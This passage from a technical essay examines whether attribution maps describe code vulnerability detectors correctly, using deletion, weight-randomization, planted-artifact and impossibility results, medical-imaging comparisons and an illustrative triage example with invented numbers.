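| SmoothGrad | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Random maps | 0.08 | 0.18 |

On Devign, most methods score about the same as random maps. Ganz and colleagues blame the detector, which labelled only 55.68% of functions correctly. If a detector's predictions hardly depend on the code, there is little for any map to show.

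The high scores of Integrated Gradients and CAM complicate this. Devign found 90% of the flawed functions, but only 55% of the functions it flagged were flawed, so it must have flagged more than four-fifths of all functions. A detector can still get a decent F1 score that way. Flagging every function gives 0.67 when half are flawed, and Devign scored 0.69. Deleting whatever makes the detector flag functions will then lower the F1 score, even if its flags have almost nothing to do with flaws. So Integrated Gradients may well have accurately shown what Devign relied on, even though Devign was a poor detector.

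On ReVeal, random maps beat every method except CAM. The detector is the same for every method, so a weak detector can't explain why a random order finds more influential nodes than SmoothGrad does. Eight of the twelve methods tied at 0.10, and the same eight tied at 0.71 on a measure of how much a map's top nodes stay the same after the graph loses random edges. Such agreement between different methods suggests that they share a fault.

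Removal shift may explain part of the random maps' lead, though. ReVeal had an accuracy of about 85%, and its precision and recall were both about 58%. These figures imply that roughly 18% of its test functions were flawed, so a detector that labeled every function clean would be about 82% accurate, 3 points below ReVeal. Deleting random nodes lowered ReVeal's accuracy by far more than 3 points, so it must have caused false alarms on clean functions, perhaps because deletions scattered over the whole graph damage it more than deletions in one place.

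### Deleting the node that the maps mark

Many of the maps gave most of the relevance to the root of the syntax tree, but deleting the root nodes lowered accuracy by only 8% for BGNN4VD, 5% for ReVeal and 0% for Devign.

Deleting the root alone is a more specific test than descriptive accuracy because it checks the one thing in the map that looks wrong. The median code graph for ReVeal has 333 nodes, so removing the top 10% deletes about 33 at once, and the root's contribution to the result can't be separated from that of the others.

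The result is strongest for BGNN4VD, which lost about 8 points when it could have lost at least 34, but came close to guessing when fewer than 10% of its nodes were removed in SmoothGrad's order. Devign's 0% loss means little, because Devign was already barely better than guessing. ReVeal's 5% loss is more than it would have lost by labeling every function clean, so it may have depended on the root. The experiment therefore indicates that the explanations are at fault for BGNN4VD, but it is inconclusive for the other two detectors.

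In a graph network, the root gathers information from the nodes below it. So even BGNN4VD might use what the root has gathered but still work without it, because the other nodes contain the same information. This is the same problem as with the two unchecked copies.

Adding the suspicious code to functions that lack it can reveal an effect that deletion misses. Deleting one of the two copies has no effect, but adding a copy to a function that has none raises the score from 0.05 to 0.95. To check the null test in `read_name`, one can delete it from functions the detector flags and insert it into functions the detector classifies as clean. If neither edit changes the output in a large sample of functions, the map is probably wrong about the detector. A root can't be added because every code graph already has one, but the roots of two functions could be swapped.

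### Randomizing the weights

Another approach is to damage the model and see whether its maps change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. ("Saliency map" is a common name for an attribution map of an image.) Once every layer has been randomized, the network has lost everything it learned, so a map that reflected that learning should look completely different.

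Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero during the backward pass, failed, and so did its combination with GradCAM. Their maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network was random. Such maps can't help find a fault in a model, because they would look the same without the fault.

Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. After several blocks of a large network were randomized, the map still showed the bird from the photograph, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their relevance stayed similar. But the signs of the relevance values became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

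The bird remains visible because Integrated Gradients multiplies each gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline. The input can affect maps of code in the same way. If 30 of the 50 tokens in a VulDeePecker snippet are padded with zero vectors and the baseline is also zero, all 30 get a relevance of 0, whatever the weights are. Maps of two unrelated networks would therefore agree on more than half the snippet.

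In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the training labels and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. These networks could only guess on new images. Their gradient maps differed substantially from those of a properly trained network, but Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the handwritten digit, and Integrated Gradients maps still showed its shape. The team warns that an analyst could easily mistake such a map for a legitimate one.

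Passing is much weaker evidence than failing. A method that returned new random numbers every time would pass both tests, because its maps would never be similar. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) infers from the low similarity of its maps after randomization that the marked regions are what the model sees. The test can't support that conclusion, because it shows only that the maps depend on the weights in some way.

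A failed test can be ambiguous too. When a picture contains a single object, maps of a trained network and a random one may both show it because nothing else is there. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. In trained networks, both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation marked that object, and their maps clearly differed from those of a random network. The paper concludes that the original test's outcome depends on the data, and that the test gives no reason to prefer one method over the other.

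For code, the test would have to be repeated on the detector being explained. In the 2021 study of graph detectors, Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients scored identically on all four quality criteria for all three detectors. Either setting negative gradients to zero, as Guided Backpropagation does, made no difference in those networks, or the software did not apply that step. In both cases, the method's failure on photographs would be weak evidence about these maps.

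### Planting a feature the model must use

Randomization can show that a method ignores the model, but not that it describes the model correctly. Testing whether it does requires a model whose basis for its predictions is known. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tried to make one by placing every bird in a set of training pictures on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network then assigned 97% of backgrounds without an animal to the animal paired with them in training.

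The team compared maps from 15 methods with two versions of the correct map, using a visual similarity score that is 1 for identical images and almost 0 for random ones. The simpler version assigns all relevance to the background and none to the animal. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against it, and two scored below 0.08. The other version weights the background by each method's own map of the empty background. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against this version, and the team concluded that the maps identify the planted background.

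That conclusion relies on comparing each method partly with itself. The two methods that scored below 0.08 against the simple answer scored highest, at 0.89 and 0.98, against the answer derived from their own maps. These two methods, based on squares and variances of noisy gradients, also did best in the experiments with retraining.

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) raise the more basic objection that a map that marked the animal might have been right. They trained a network on the same kind of pictures, and it was highly accurate on backgrounds alone but also on animals alone, so the background was enough for a correct answer but the network did not need it.

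Their own design removes this ambiguity:

1. Take pictures of two similar bird species and keep each label with probability $r$, otherwise switch it. At $r = 0.5$ the labels are random.
2. Add an artifact, such as a watermark, to every picture whose new label is positive.
3. Train a network and measure its accuracy on new pictures that have gone through the same two steps.
4. Calculate what share of the map's total relevance lies in the area the artifact can change.

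Without the artifact, no network can have an expected accuracy above $\max(r, 1-r)$, which is 50% for random labels. The probability of getting 95% of 200 test pictures right by luck is less than 1 in $10^{40}$. A network with that accuracy must be using the artifact, so nearly all of the relevance should lie in the artifact's area.

The same design would work for code. One could label functions at random, add `LOG_EVENT` to those labelled "flawed", and train a detector. If the detector reached 95% accuracy, it would have to rely on the macro, because nothing else in the functions would be related to the labels.

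Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks with five kinds of artifact: watermarks, blurring, noise, and changes in brightness or hue. About 70 of them exceeded 95% accuracy. SHAP did best of the five explanation methods, but on average it put only 69% of the relevance in an area where a random map would have put 40%, since the area covered 40% of the picture. Results also depended heavily on the kind of artifact, and the maps often did better on pictures with a watermark than on those without one. When there is no watermark, the network bases its answer on the watermark's absence, which is hard to mark on a map. The same problem would arise with a detector that calls a function clean because it lacks `LOG_EVENT`, since the function has no such token to highlight.

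They also made the original labels partly informative, by choosing $r$ above 0.5, so that a network could use both the artifact and the bird. Here the right share is less certain, but Shapley values give a lower limit. With the bird available, a perfect network gains $1 - r$ in accuracy from the artifact. Without the bird, it gains 0.5. The average of the two, divided by the total gain of 0.5, is

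$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\,[(1 - r) + 0.5]}{0.5} = 1.5 - r$$

At $r = 0.8$, for example, at least 70% of the relevance should go to the artifact. For watermarks, the share that SHAP assigned to the artifact fell as expected when $r$ rose, but this did not happen for the other artifacts, even though SHAP is supposed to approximate Shapley values.

A test on text bears more directly on LineVul, which ranks lines by the model's attention. Researchers gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. Because the labels were random, the network could reach its accuracy of more than 97% only by using the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and got 8.6% of the attention. Their average share of attention over eleven training runs was 10.3%. Attention therefore revealed almost nothing about what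 the network used. The network was smaller than LineVul and of a different type, but the result is a good reason not to assume that attention explains LineVul's alarms.

Zhou's team also tested models that select a few words first and classify the review from those words alone. These models selected the articles almost perfectly. But when only the articles in one half of each review matched the label, some models also selected useless articles from the other half. So a model may select words that don't affect its answer, even when it can use only the words it selects.

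### Artifacts that nobody suspects

The researchers in these tests knew where to look, but a developer who inspects maps for artifacts usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the pictures of one class.

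To confirm that a network relied on an artifact, they added it to pictures of other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the class with the artifact. They called a network "spurious" if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and "normal" if it switched less than 10% of the time for every artifact. This check uses no attribution map, and works the same way as inserting a null test into clean functions.

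They then computed maps for pictures with the hospital tag and compared them with an ideal map that marks only the tag. The first number in each cell is the similarity for a network that relies on the tag, and the second is for one that ignores it.

| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
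| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The maps match the tag fairly well when the network relies on it, and nearly as well when it does not. For dogs, the gradient maps match the tag slightly better for the network that ignores it than for the one that relies on it. So a developer who saw the tag marked could not conclude that the network used it. The numbers measure the visual similarity of whole images, not the share of relevance on the tag, and may understate the difference between the networks. They are still the most direct evidence that a map can mark an artifact the model does not use.

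The team also compared the maps of both kinds of network on ordinary pictures without a tag. The similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42 for three of the methods and between 0.64 and 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation. They conclude that the maps would not alert anyone to an artifact they don't already suspect. The numbers support this only for Guided Backpropagation, since the other values indicate weak similarity on the team's own scale. But a map can't mark a tag that isn't in the picture, and a developer normally has no clean network for comparison. Reliance on blurred backgrounds was even harder to see in the maps. All the methods showed it poorly, even when the researchers knew about the blur.

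The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how strongly they would recommend a dog classifier on a scale from 1 to 5. Some were warned about possible artifacts. For a classifier that relied on an artifact, the median rating was 4 among people who saw only predictions and 3 among those who also saw SmoothGrad maps, whether or not they had been warned. The maps made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. Only the group that was warned and used TCAV rejected it, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user chooses in advance.

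An earlier study with 54 people, part of the 2020 experiments, had a similar outcome. Participants gave the classifier trained on planted backgrounds median ratings of 2 or 3, and most said that the maps did not highlight what they expected. Some recommended the classifier anyway. Participants firmly rejected a classifier trained on wrong labels, but mostly because its predictions were wrong. The maps would have helped little, since maps of the same picture from networks trained with the right and the wrong label had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.99.

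*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the negative conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown artifacts. It proposes a measure for comparing different types of explanation. But a method for telling two sets of maps apart may not help a developer who has only one set.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

A different explanation method may not avoid these failures. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a limit for methods that are complete and linear, two popular properties. A method is complete if the relevance values add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's relevance depends only on its own function. SHAP and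 Integrated Gradients have both properties.

Suppose a detector uses only a function's length, and its score is 0.1 at the baseline of 0 lines and 0.7 for a function of 60 lines. Because length is the only feature, completeness requires its relevance to be 0.6. The score might still be rising at 60 lines, so that adding a line would raise it, or it might have peaked at 50 and be falling, so that adding a line would lower it. The relevance is 0.6 in both cases. If the score at 60 lines were also 0.1, the relevance would be 0, however steeply the score was changing there.

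Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs of models exist for any behaviour near the input and any relevance value, because one can always bend the function further away to make the total come out right. Suppose someone uses the relevance of a feature to decide whether the model responds to small changes in it. Let sensitivity be the probability of noticing a response that exists, and specificity the probability of reporting none when there is none, each for the least favourable model. Then

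$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, and no rule based on such a map can guarantee anything better.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its present value, with some of the baseline outside the range of interest. The team says the proof also extends to features with more than a few distinct values. The theorem also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to include functions made of straight pieces, as ordinary neural networks are. It doesn't cover a feature that is only present or absent, such as `LOG_EVENT` in the earlier example. It also doesn't contradict the good descriptive accuracy of Integrated Gradients in the security experiments, which measured the effect of setting features to zero, not of changing them slightly.

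People may also not need a guarantee that holds for even the least favourable model, so the team trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all the tests. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but all the methods were close to guessing on images.

Several things remain possible. All these methods describe a linear model correctly, and plain gradients reliably show the effect of a sufficiently small change in any smooth model. For larger changes, one can simply change the feature many times and record the output. This requires a limit $L$ on how fast the output can change. To find out whether varying a feature within a range $\delta$ ever changes the output by at least $\varepsilon$, one can try $n$ random values, which gives

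$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

with no false alarms. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, five tries already give 92%. The number grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, the team estimates about 20,000 tries for a sensitivity above 90%. That is slow for a whole function but practical for one suspicious line, and a map can at least suggest which line to test.

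*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. Suppose `LOG_EVENT` and the function-name prefix `lg_` always occur together. One training run may produce a detector that relies on the macro, and another an equally accurate detector that relies on the prefix. A faithful ranking puts the macro first for one and the prefix first for the other, so it can't stay the same unless it leaves their order unspecified. A map that changes after retraining may therefore reflect a real change in the features the detector relies on, rather than a fault in the explanation method.

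### From planted features to natural ones

*AttributionLab* (2023) avoids doubts about the right answer by making the whole test synthetic. It acknowledges that such settings may look primitive next to real datasets and the networks trained on them, but presents them as a controlled way to check a method before use.

We don't know how far success in such tests carries over to natural artifacts. In experiments by Zhou's team, methods that found a watermark often did worse on a change of brightness or hue in the same kind of picture. If success doesn't carry over from one planted artifact to another, it may not carry over to a natural one that nobody has identified. Zhou and colleagues suggest using generative models to plant more realistic features, which would narrow the gap between planted and natural artifacts. Failure is more informative than success, because a method that misses an artifact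 when the network has nothing else to rely on is unlikely to do better when the evidence is mixed.

For vulnerability detectors, a planted macro would be a reasonable stand-in for a telltale name or error message, but not for code layout. One could reformat every function labelled "flawed" in a different style, so that an accurate detector would have to rely on layout. But this artifact would cover nearly the whole function, so every map, even a random one, would put almost all its relevance on the artifact.

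## What should an attribution map pass before a safety decision rests on it?

The tests a map has to pass depend on what the decision assumes about it. A developer who retrains a detector because of a map assumes that the detector relied on the marked code. An analyst who closes a warning after reading ten marked lines assumes that any flaw would be in those lines. A 2026 review of medical imaging research, *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical ultrasound*, recommends starting from a testable claim about the explanation. For a vulnerability detector, the claim is usually one of these three:

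| Claim | Tests that bear on it | What failure means | Irrelevant to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The model used this" | Removing and inserting the marked code, randomizing the weights, planting an artifact | The map may be wrong about the detector | Agreement with experts, crashes or recorded flaws |
| "The model used the right thing" | All of the above, then patching the flaw, harmless edits and code from another source | The detector is at fault, even if the map is right | Sparsity, and how convincing the map looks |
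| "The flaw is here" | Recorded flaws, crashes or expert inspection | The map sends analysts to the wrong lines | Descriptive accuracy, randomized weights, planted artifacts |

### "The model used this"

1. Measure descriptive accuracy with at least two ways of removing code, such as deleting lines and replacing them with neutral code, and at several values of $k$, such as 1, 3, 5 and 10 lines.
2. Score random lines in the same way, and also a trivial rule, such as always marking the function's signature and the lines just below it.
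3. Insert the marked code into functions that the detector classifies as clean.
4. Randomize the detector's weights and compute the maps again.
5. Plant an artifact in the team's own training data, train a second detector that has to rely on it, and check whether the explanation method marks it.

If which attribution method scores better depends on how code is removed, the scores partly measure the effect of the removal. Testing several values of $k$ helps reveal duplicated evidence, such as two unchecked copy operations in one function.

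The trivial rule shows how high a score can be without any explanation method. Deleting the signature of `read_name` leaves code that won't compile, so the detector's score might fall regardless of what it had learned. Randomly chosen lines can also be hard to beat. In tests on brain scans and chest X-rays, *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* found that random maps sometimes did better than established methods.

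Randomizing the weights can still catch a bad method. A 2026 veterinary study, *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle*, randomized only the last block of its image classifiers. The predicted class changed for between a third and two thirds of the pictures, but maps from the LeGrad method still correlated above 0.93 with the originals. The researchers published maps from a different method instead, and called passing the test a weak guarantee.

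The planted artifact should resemble the one the team suspects and appear in the same kind of data, because an attribution method that reveals one artifact may miss another.

A failed removal test is ambiguous on its own when evidence may be duplicated, but the insertion test can often resolve the ambiguity. A method that misses the planted artifact, or whose maps stay largely the same after randomization, is a poor choice for this detector.

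### "The model used the right thing"

If the map passes those tests, someone who understands the code has to judge whether the marked parts are relevant to the flaw. The team should then test the detector directly by checking that its answer changes when the flaw is patched but not when the code is reformatted or renamed.

The team should also test the detector on whole projects that contributed nothing to the training data. A worse result there may come from irrelevant features or from something else, such as an alarm threshold that no longer fits, which happened when Le and Huynh tested their detector on later code. The team should therefore check the ranking of functions separately from the number of alarms.

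If the detector fails, the team has to change the training data or the detector, not the explanation method.

### "The flaw is here"

This claim needs evidence from outside the detector, usually for a random sample of its warnings. Experts should record the flawed lines before they see any map, so the map can't influence them. The team should also decide beforehand what counts as a match, for example the line that crashes, a line the patch changes, or any line within three of either.

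A baseline is necessary here too, because ten random lines from a 40-line function will include a single flawed line 25% of the time. *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction* applied the same reasoning to MRI scans by comparing the share of relevance inside a lesion with the share of the image that the lesion covers. For code, a simple and useful baseline is to mark every call to `memcpy` and similar functions. In a crash test, marking a function's opening lines is a stronger baseline than it seems, because the program runs them before almost any crash inside that function.

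Teams sometimes ask analysts to rate maps instead of locating flaws themselves. Such ratings need controls, because if analysts rate random maps of code as useful, their ratings of the real ones mean little. In *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023), three radiologists rated 160 maps of chest X-rays, including ten random maps and ten that the researchers had drawn from the known location of the collapsed lung.

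Analysts can't learn anything about the flaws the detector missed from a sample of its warnings. The detector doesn't flag the functions that contain those flaws, so analysts never see attribution maps for them.

### Intervals and disagreements

The team should report every score with an interval. The explanation method, the detector's training and the fuzzer can all give different results on a second run, so the team should repeat each one and report the spread. It should also estimate how much the result depends on which functions were in the sample. If the sample covers several projects, resampling single functions would make the interval too narrow, because functions from one project resemble each other. The team should resample whole projects instead.

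Averages can also hide disagreement between methods. The report should give the percentage of warnings for which two methods share fewer than, say, five of their top ten lines, and the results for those warnings. Any examples it includes should be chosen by a rule fixed in advance, because it is easy to find a few maps that look good.

### What the steps cost

Most tests of whether the model used the marked code take little compute. Testing three ways of removing code at four values of $k$ on 1,000 functions takes 12,000 runs of the detector, plus the time to compute the maps. On VulDeePecker, Warnecke and colleagues needed less than a millisecond per map for plain gradients, 0.4 seconds for Integrated Gradients and 6.1 seconds for LEMNA. At those speeds, computing maps for 1,000 snippets takes from under a second with plain gradients to about an hour and 42 minutes with LEMNA.

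| Step | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Deletion, random and trivial baselines, repeated runs | Computer time only |
| Randomized weights | Access to the weights |
| Planted artifact | Training data and at least one new training run |
| Reformatting and renaming | Standard tools |
| Neutral replacement code, patches, recorded flaws | Experts |
| Crashes | Programs that run, a fuzzer and a way to feed them inputs |

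It makes sense to do the steps that take the least work first, because an expert needn't review a method that does no better than picking lines at random. How much work the crash test takes depends on the project. Ganz and colleagues say their method suits the open-source programs in OSS-Fuzz, which already fuzzes them.

An outside auditor may not have access to the weights. Warnecke and colleagues tried to work around this by training copies of two malware classifiers, Drebin+ and Mimicus+, on the originals' outputs. The copies' maps shared about 70% of their top ten features with the original's maps for Drebin+, and about 55% for Mimicus+. This overlap was higher than LIME, SHAP and LEMNA achieved without the weights, but an auditor who relied on a copy would still get many of the top features wrong.

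### Choosing a method for triage

All the numbers in this example are invented. A team has a detector that flags functions of about 40 lines, and it must choose between two explanation methods for selecting the ten lines it will show analysts with each warning. Experts inspect 160 random warnings, find that 100 are real flaws, and record one flawed line for each real flaw. For each method, the table shows how much the detector's score drops when the ten lines are removed, and how often those lines include the recorded one.

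| Lines chosen by | Drop, lines deleted | Drop, neutral code instead | Flawed line included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.52 | 0.45 | 48 of 100 |
| Method B | 0.31 | 0.24 | 66 of 100 |
| First ten lines | 0.22 | 0.10 | 28 of 100 |
| Random lines | 0.15 | 0.06 | 25 of 100 |

Method A has the higher descriptive accuracy with both ways of removing code, while Method B lists more of the flaws. Both do better than the baselines on every measure.

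To check whether Method B's lead could be luck, the team compares the methods flaw by flaw. Both listed the flawed line in 38 cases, only Method A in 10, only Method B in 28, and neither in 24. With $a = 10$, $b = 28$ and $n = 100$, the difference and its standard error are

$$d = \frac{b-a}{n} = 0.18, \qquad SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{a + b - \frac{(b-a)^2}{n}} = 0.059$$

The 95% interval, $d \pm 1.96\,SE$, runs from 6 to 30 percentage points, so the lead is probably real. With the same proportions in a sample of only 25 flaws, the interval would run from −5 to 41, and the team couldn't tell which method was better.

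The team then looks at the 28 flaws that only Method B listed. In 21 of them, Method A ranked a call to a logging function first. They insert that call into 200 functions that the detector had classified as clean, and the detector flags 70 of them. When they insert a different harmless call instead, it flags 4. The detector therefore relies on the logging call, and Method A described the detector accurately.

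So the developers use Method A's maps to find out what is wrong with the training data, and the analysts get Method B's until a better detector is ready. After retraining, the team has to repeat the comparison.

Results on a second project are less encouraging. The detector flags 80% of the known flaws in the team's own code but only 45 of 100 in the other project, so 55 flaws never reach an analyst. Method B still does better than Method A, listing the flawed line for 24 of the 45 flagged flaws compared with 16.

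The team must also decide whether analysts may close a warning if the ten lines look harmless. In the team's own code, analysts following this rule would dismiss 34 of the 100 real flaws with Method B and 52 with Method A. Reading both lists would reduce this to 24, but could mean reading 20 of the 40 lines, and 20 random lines would include half of the flaws. The team therefore uses Method B's map to choose where an analyst starts reading, and requires the analyst to read the whole function before closing a warning.

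### Stability and manipulation

Two further criteria matter where mistakes could do serious harm. One is stability, which means the same method gives the same answer for the same input. Otherwise two analysts can be shown different lines for the same warning, and nobody can reproduce the basis of a decision afterwards. In tests by Warnecke and colleagues, LIME, SHAP and LEMNA repeated less than half of their top features between runs on all four security systems.

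More altered copies of the input might help. The team's LIME and LEMNA used 500 copies per map, which is very few for an app with hundreds of thousands of instructions. Fixing the random numbers would make every run identical, but the map would still depend on an arbitrary choice of those numbers. Stability also doesn't show that a map is useful, since a rule that always marks the signature has a perfect overlap of 1.

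Methods that alter the input can also fail to produce a usable map when too few of the altered copies change the model's answer. In Drebin+, only 31% of harmless apps had at least 5% of their copies classified as malware. Warnecke and colleagues therefore estimate that more than 65% of the whole dataset had degenerate explanations, and they show one SHAP map that is all zeros. An analyst could misread such a map as a sign that nothing is wrong, so the team should count empty maps and display them as failures.

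The other criterion is resistance to manipulation, because someone can alter a map without changing the prediction it is supposed to explain. Warnecke and colleagues gave all six methods their lowest rating on this, but considered the practical threat to security systems hard to assess. The risk is greatest when someone benefits from a reassuring map, such as the author of malicious code or a vendor whose product is under review. In those cases, an auditor should compute the maps independently and shouldn't accept any map as proof that code is harmless.

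### Maps checked against radiologists

The claim that the flaw is in the place a map marks has been tested more thoroughly for medical images than for code. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven explanation methods with radiologists on ten conditions. Two radiologists outlined each condition as the reference, and a separate group outlined the same images to show how well humans agree. A map scored a hit when its highest point was inside the reference outline.

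GradCAM was generally the best of the seven, but on average its overlap with the reference was 26.6% worse than the second group's, and its hit rate was 29.4% worse. Results varied a lot by condition, with GradCAM's overlap 76% worse than the radiologists' for lung lesions but 56% better for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung.

The classifier recognised support devices such as tubes very well, scoring 0.969 where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but its maps hit the device only 36% of the time. An accurate model can therefore have maps that point to the wrong place. The comparison included only conditions that the classifier had detected correctly, so missed diagnoses can't explain the gap. Saporta and colleagues say it is hard to know whether the model or the explanation method was at fault. In *Solving the 'black box'*, Ridley quotes the team's conclusion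 that such maps are "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical" decisions.

Some evidence also favours attribution maps. Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, tracked the eyes of five radiologists. On one measure, GradCAM maps matched where a radiologist looked about as well as another radiologist's gaze did. But the comparison did not account for which disease each map was for, and radiologists also look at places where they find nothing wrong.

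In practice, a doctor wants to know whether a particular prediction is wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them there, at Stanford, and at two hospitals in Hanoi. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of relevance inside the chest area}}{\text{share of the image that the chest area covers}}$$

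If the chest covers 60% of the image and receives 90% of the relevance, $E$ is 1.5. A uniform map has an $E$ of 1. They then calculated how often a correct alarm had a higher $E$ than a false one, and did the same for the network's confidence. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. These are the results for one of the networks, using GradCAM:

| Test site | Concentration on the chest | Confidence |
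|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Confidence predicted errors only modestly well, and the maps predicted them less well. Adding the maps to an error detector based on confidence raised its score by at most 0.011, even at the upper end of the intervals. In Hanoi it lowered the score by 0.023. At the training hospital, among alarms of equal confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so the error detector learned to treat concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, correct alarms tended to have more concentrated maps. The researchers think much of this reversal came from a different mix of diseases.

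The maps had passed the randomization test, so they depended on what the networks had learned. For the network in the table, the full map adds up to the disease score, apart from a constant. Such a map can't provide an independent check on the score, because it only shows how the evidence behind that score is distributed over the image.

Concentration on the chest is a crude measure. A false alarm for pneumonia will usually be based on something in the chest too, so a more precise measure might succeed where this one failed. Chapagai and colleagues suggest that disagreement between explanation methods might behave differently, but they didn't test that, or whether radiologists make better decisions with the maps.

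The outside check isn't possible in some fields. According to *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, specialists find it hard to mark the regions of a retinal image that matter for glaucoma, because they diagnose it from several tests and the patient's history. Code has similar cases, such as a missing permission check that could go in any of several functions. For such flaws, a team should either accept any of the plausible locations as correct or report the claim as untested.

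### Guidance from 2025 and 2026

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025), Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) accepts that explanation methods help researchers discover things and companies improve their models. But it considers their secure and reliable use in consumer protection and in assessment procedures for AI products questionable. This fits the triage example, where Method A's maps helped the developers but would have left the analysts worse off.

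ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability, in September. It is intended to describe approaches and methods for meeting the explainability goals of groups such as companies, researchers and policy makers. A specification this broad can help a team choose an approach, but the team would still have to test its own detector's maps.

A 2025 review, *Applications of artificial intelligence in non–small cell lung cancer*, recommends measuring three things separately: whether the explanation responds to changes in the input that affect the prediction, whether it stays the same across runs, and whether clinicians make better and faster decisions with it. The ultrasound review also recommends that reader studies focus on the decision the explanation is meant to support, and warns that greater reader confidence is not a benefit in itself. Such studies are rare.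 The review found ten that reported any assessment by experts or readers, and three that evaluated clinical usefulness.

For code, this advice would mean giving some analysts the map and others only the warning, then comparing how many flaws they miss and how long they take. The share of flawed lines in the top ten is only a proxy for these measures, because an analyst might find the flaw just as quickly without the map, or the map might lead them to stop reading too early.

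### Should maps count in safety decisions at all?

Arguably, maps should not be used in such decisions at all. The tests in this procedure that settle whether a detector works, such as patching the flaw or trying other projects, don't need a map. A map has no support without these tests and seems redundant once a team has run them. Chapagai and colleagues conclude that hospitals should instead base their monitoring on the model's confidence. In their Hanoi data, 57% of one network's alarms were false. Keeping only the more confident half of the alarms reduced that share to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it to 50%.

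The usual reply is that a map helps people decide what to test. A computer can easily delete each line of a 300-line function in turn, but a flaw like the one in `read_name` depends on two lines together, and 300 lines contain 44,850 pairs. If a map marks ten lines, there are only 45 pairs to test among them. This saves even more work when an expert has to write neutral replacement code for every test. A map used this way provides a hypothesis that another test has to confirm. *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, a 2024 study of tuberculosis screening, treated its heatmaps similarly. The researchers had no record of where the abnormalities were, so they examined a small selection of maps and called the exercise primarily exploratory.

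This reply is convincing as long as maps aren't the only source of hypotheses. A developer who tests only what the maps mark will probably never discover that a detector relies on indentation. Every evaluation should therefore include reformatting, patching and trying other projects, whatever the maps show.

The harm from a mistake also depends on how people use the map. Suppose it wrongly marks the null test in `read_name`. A developer who responds by deleting and inserting null tests wastes a few minutes. But if an analyst closes the warning because a null test is obviously harmless, the unchecked copy stays in the program, and no later test is likely to reveal the mistake.
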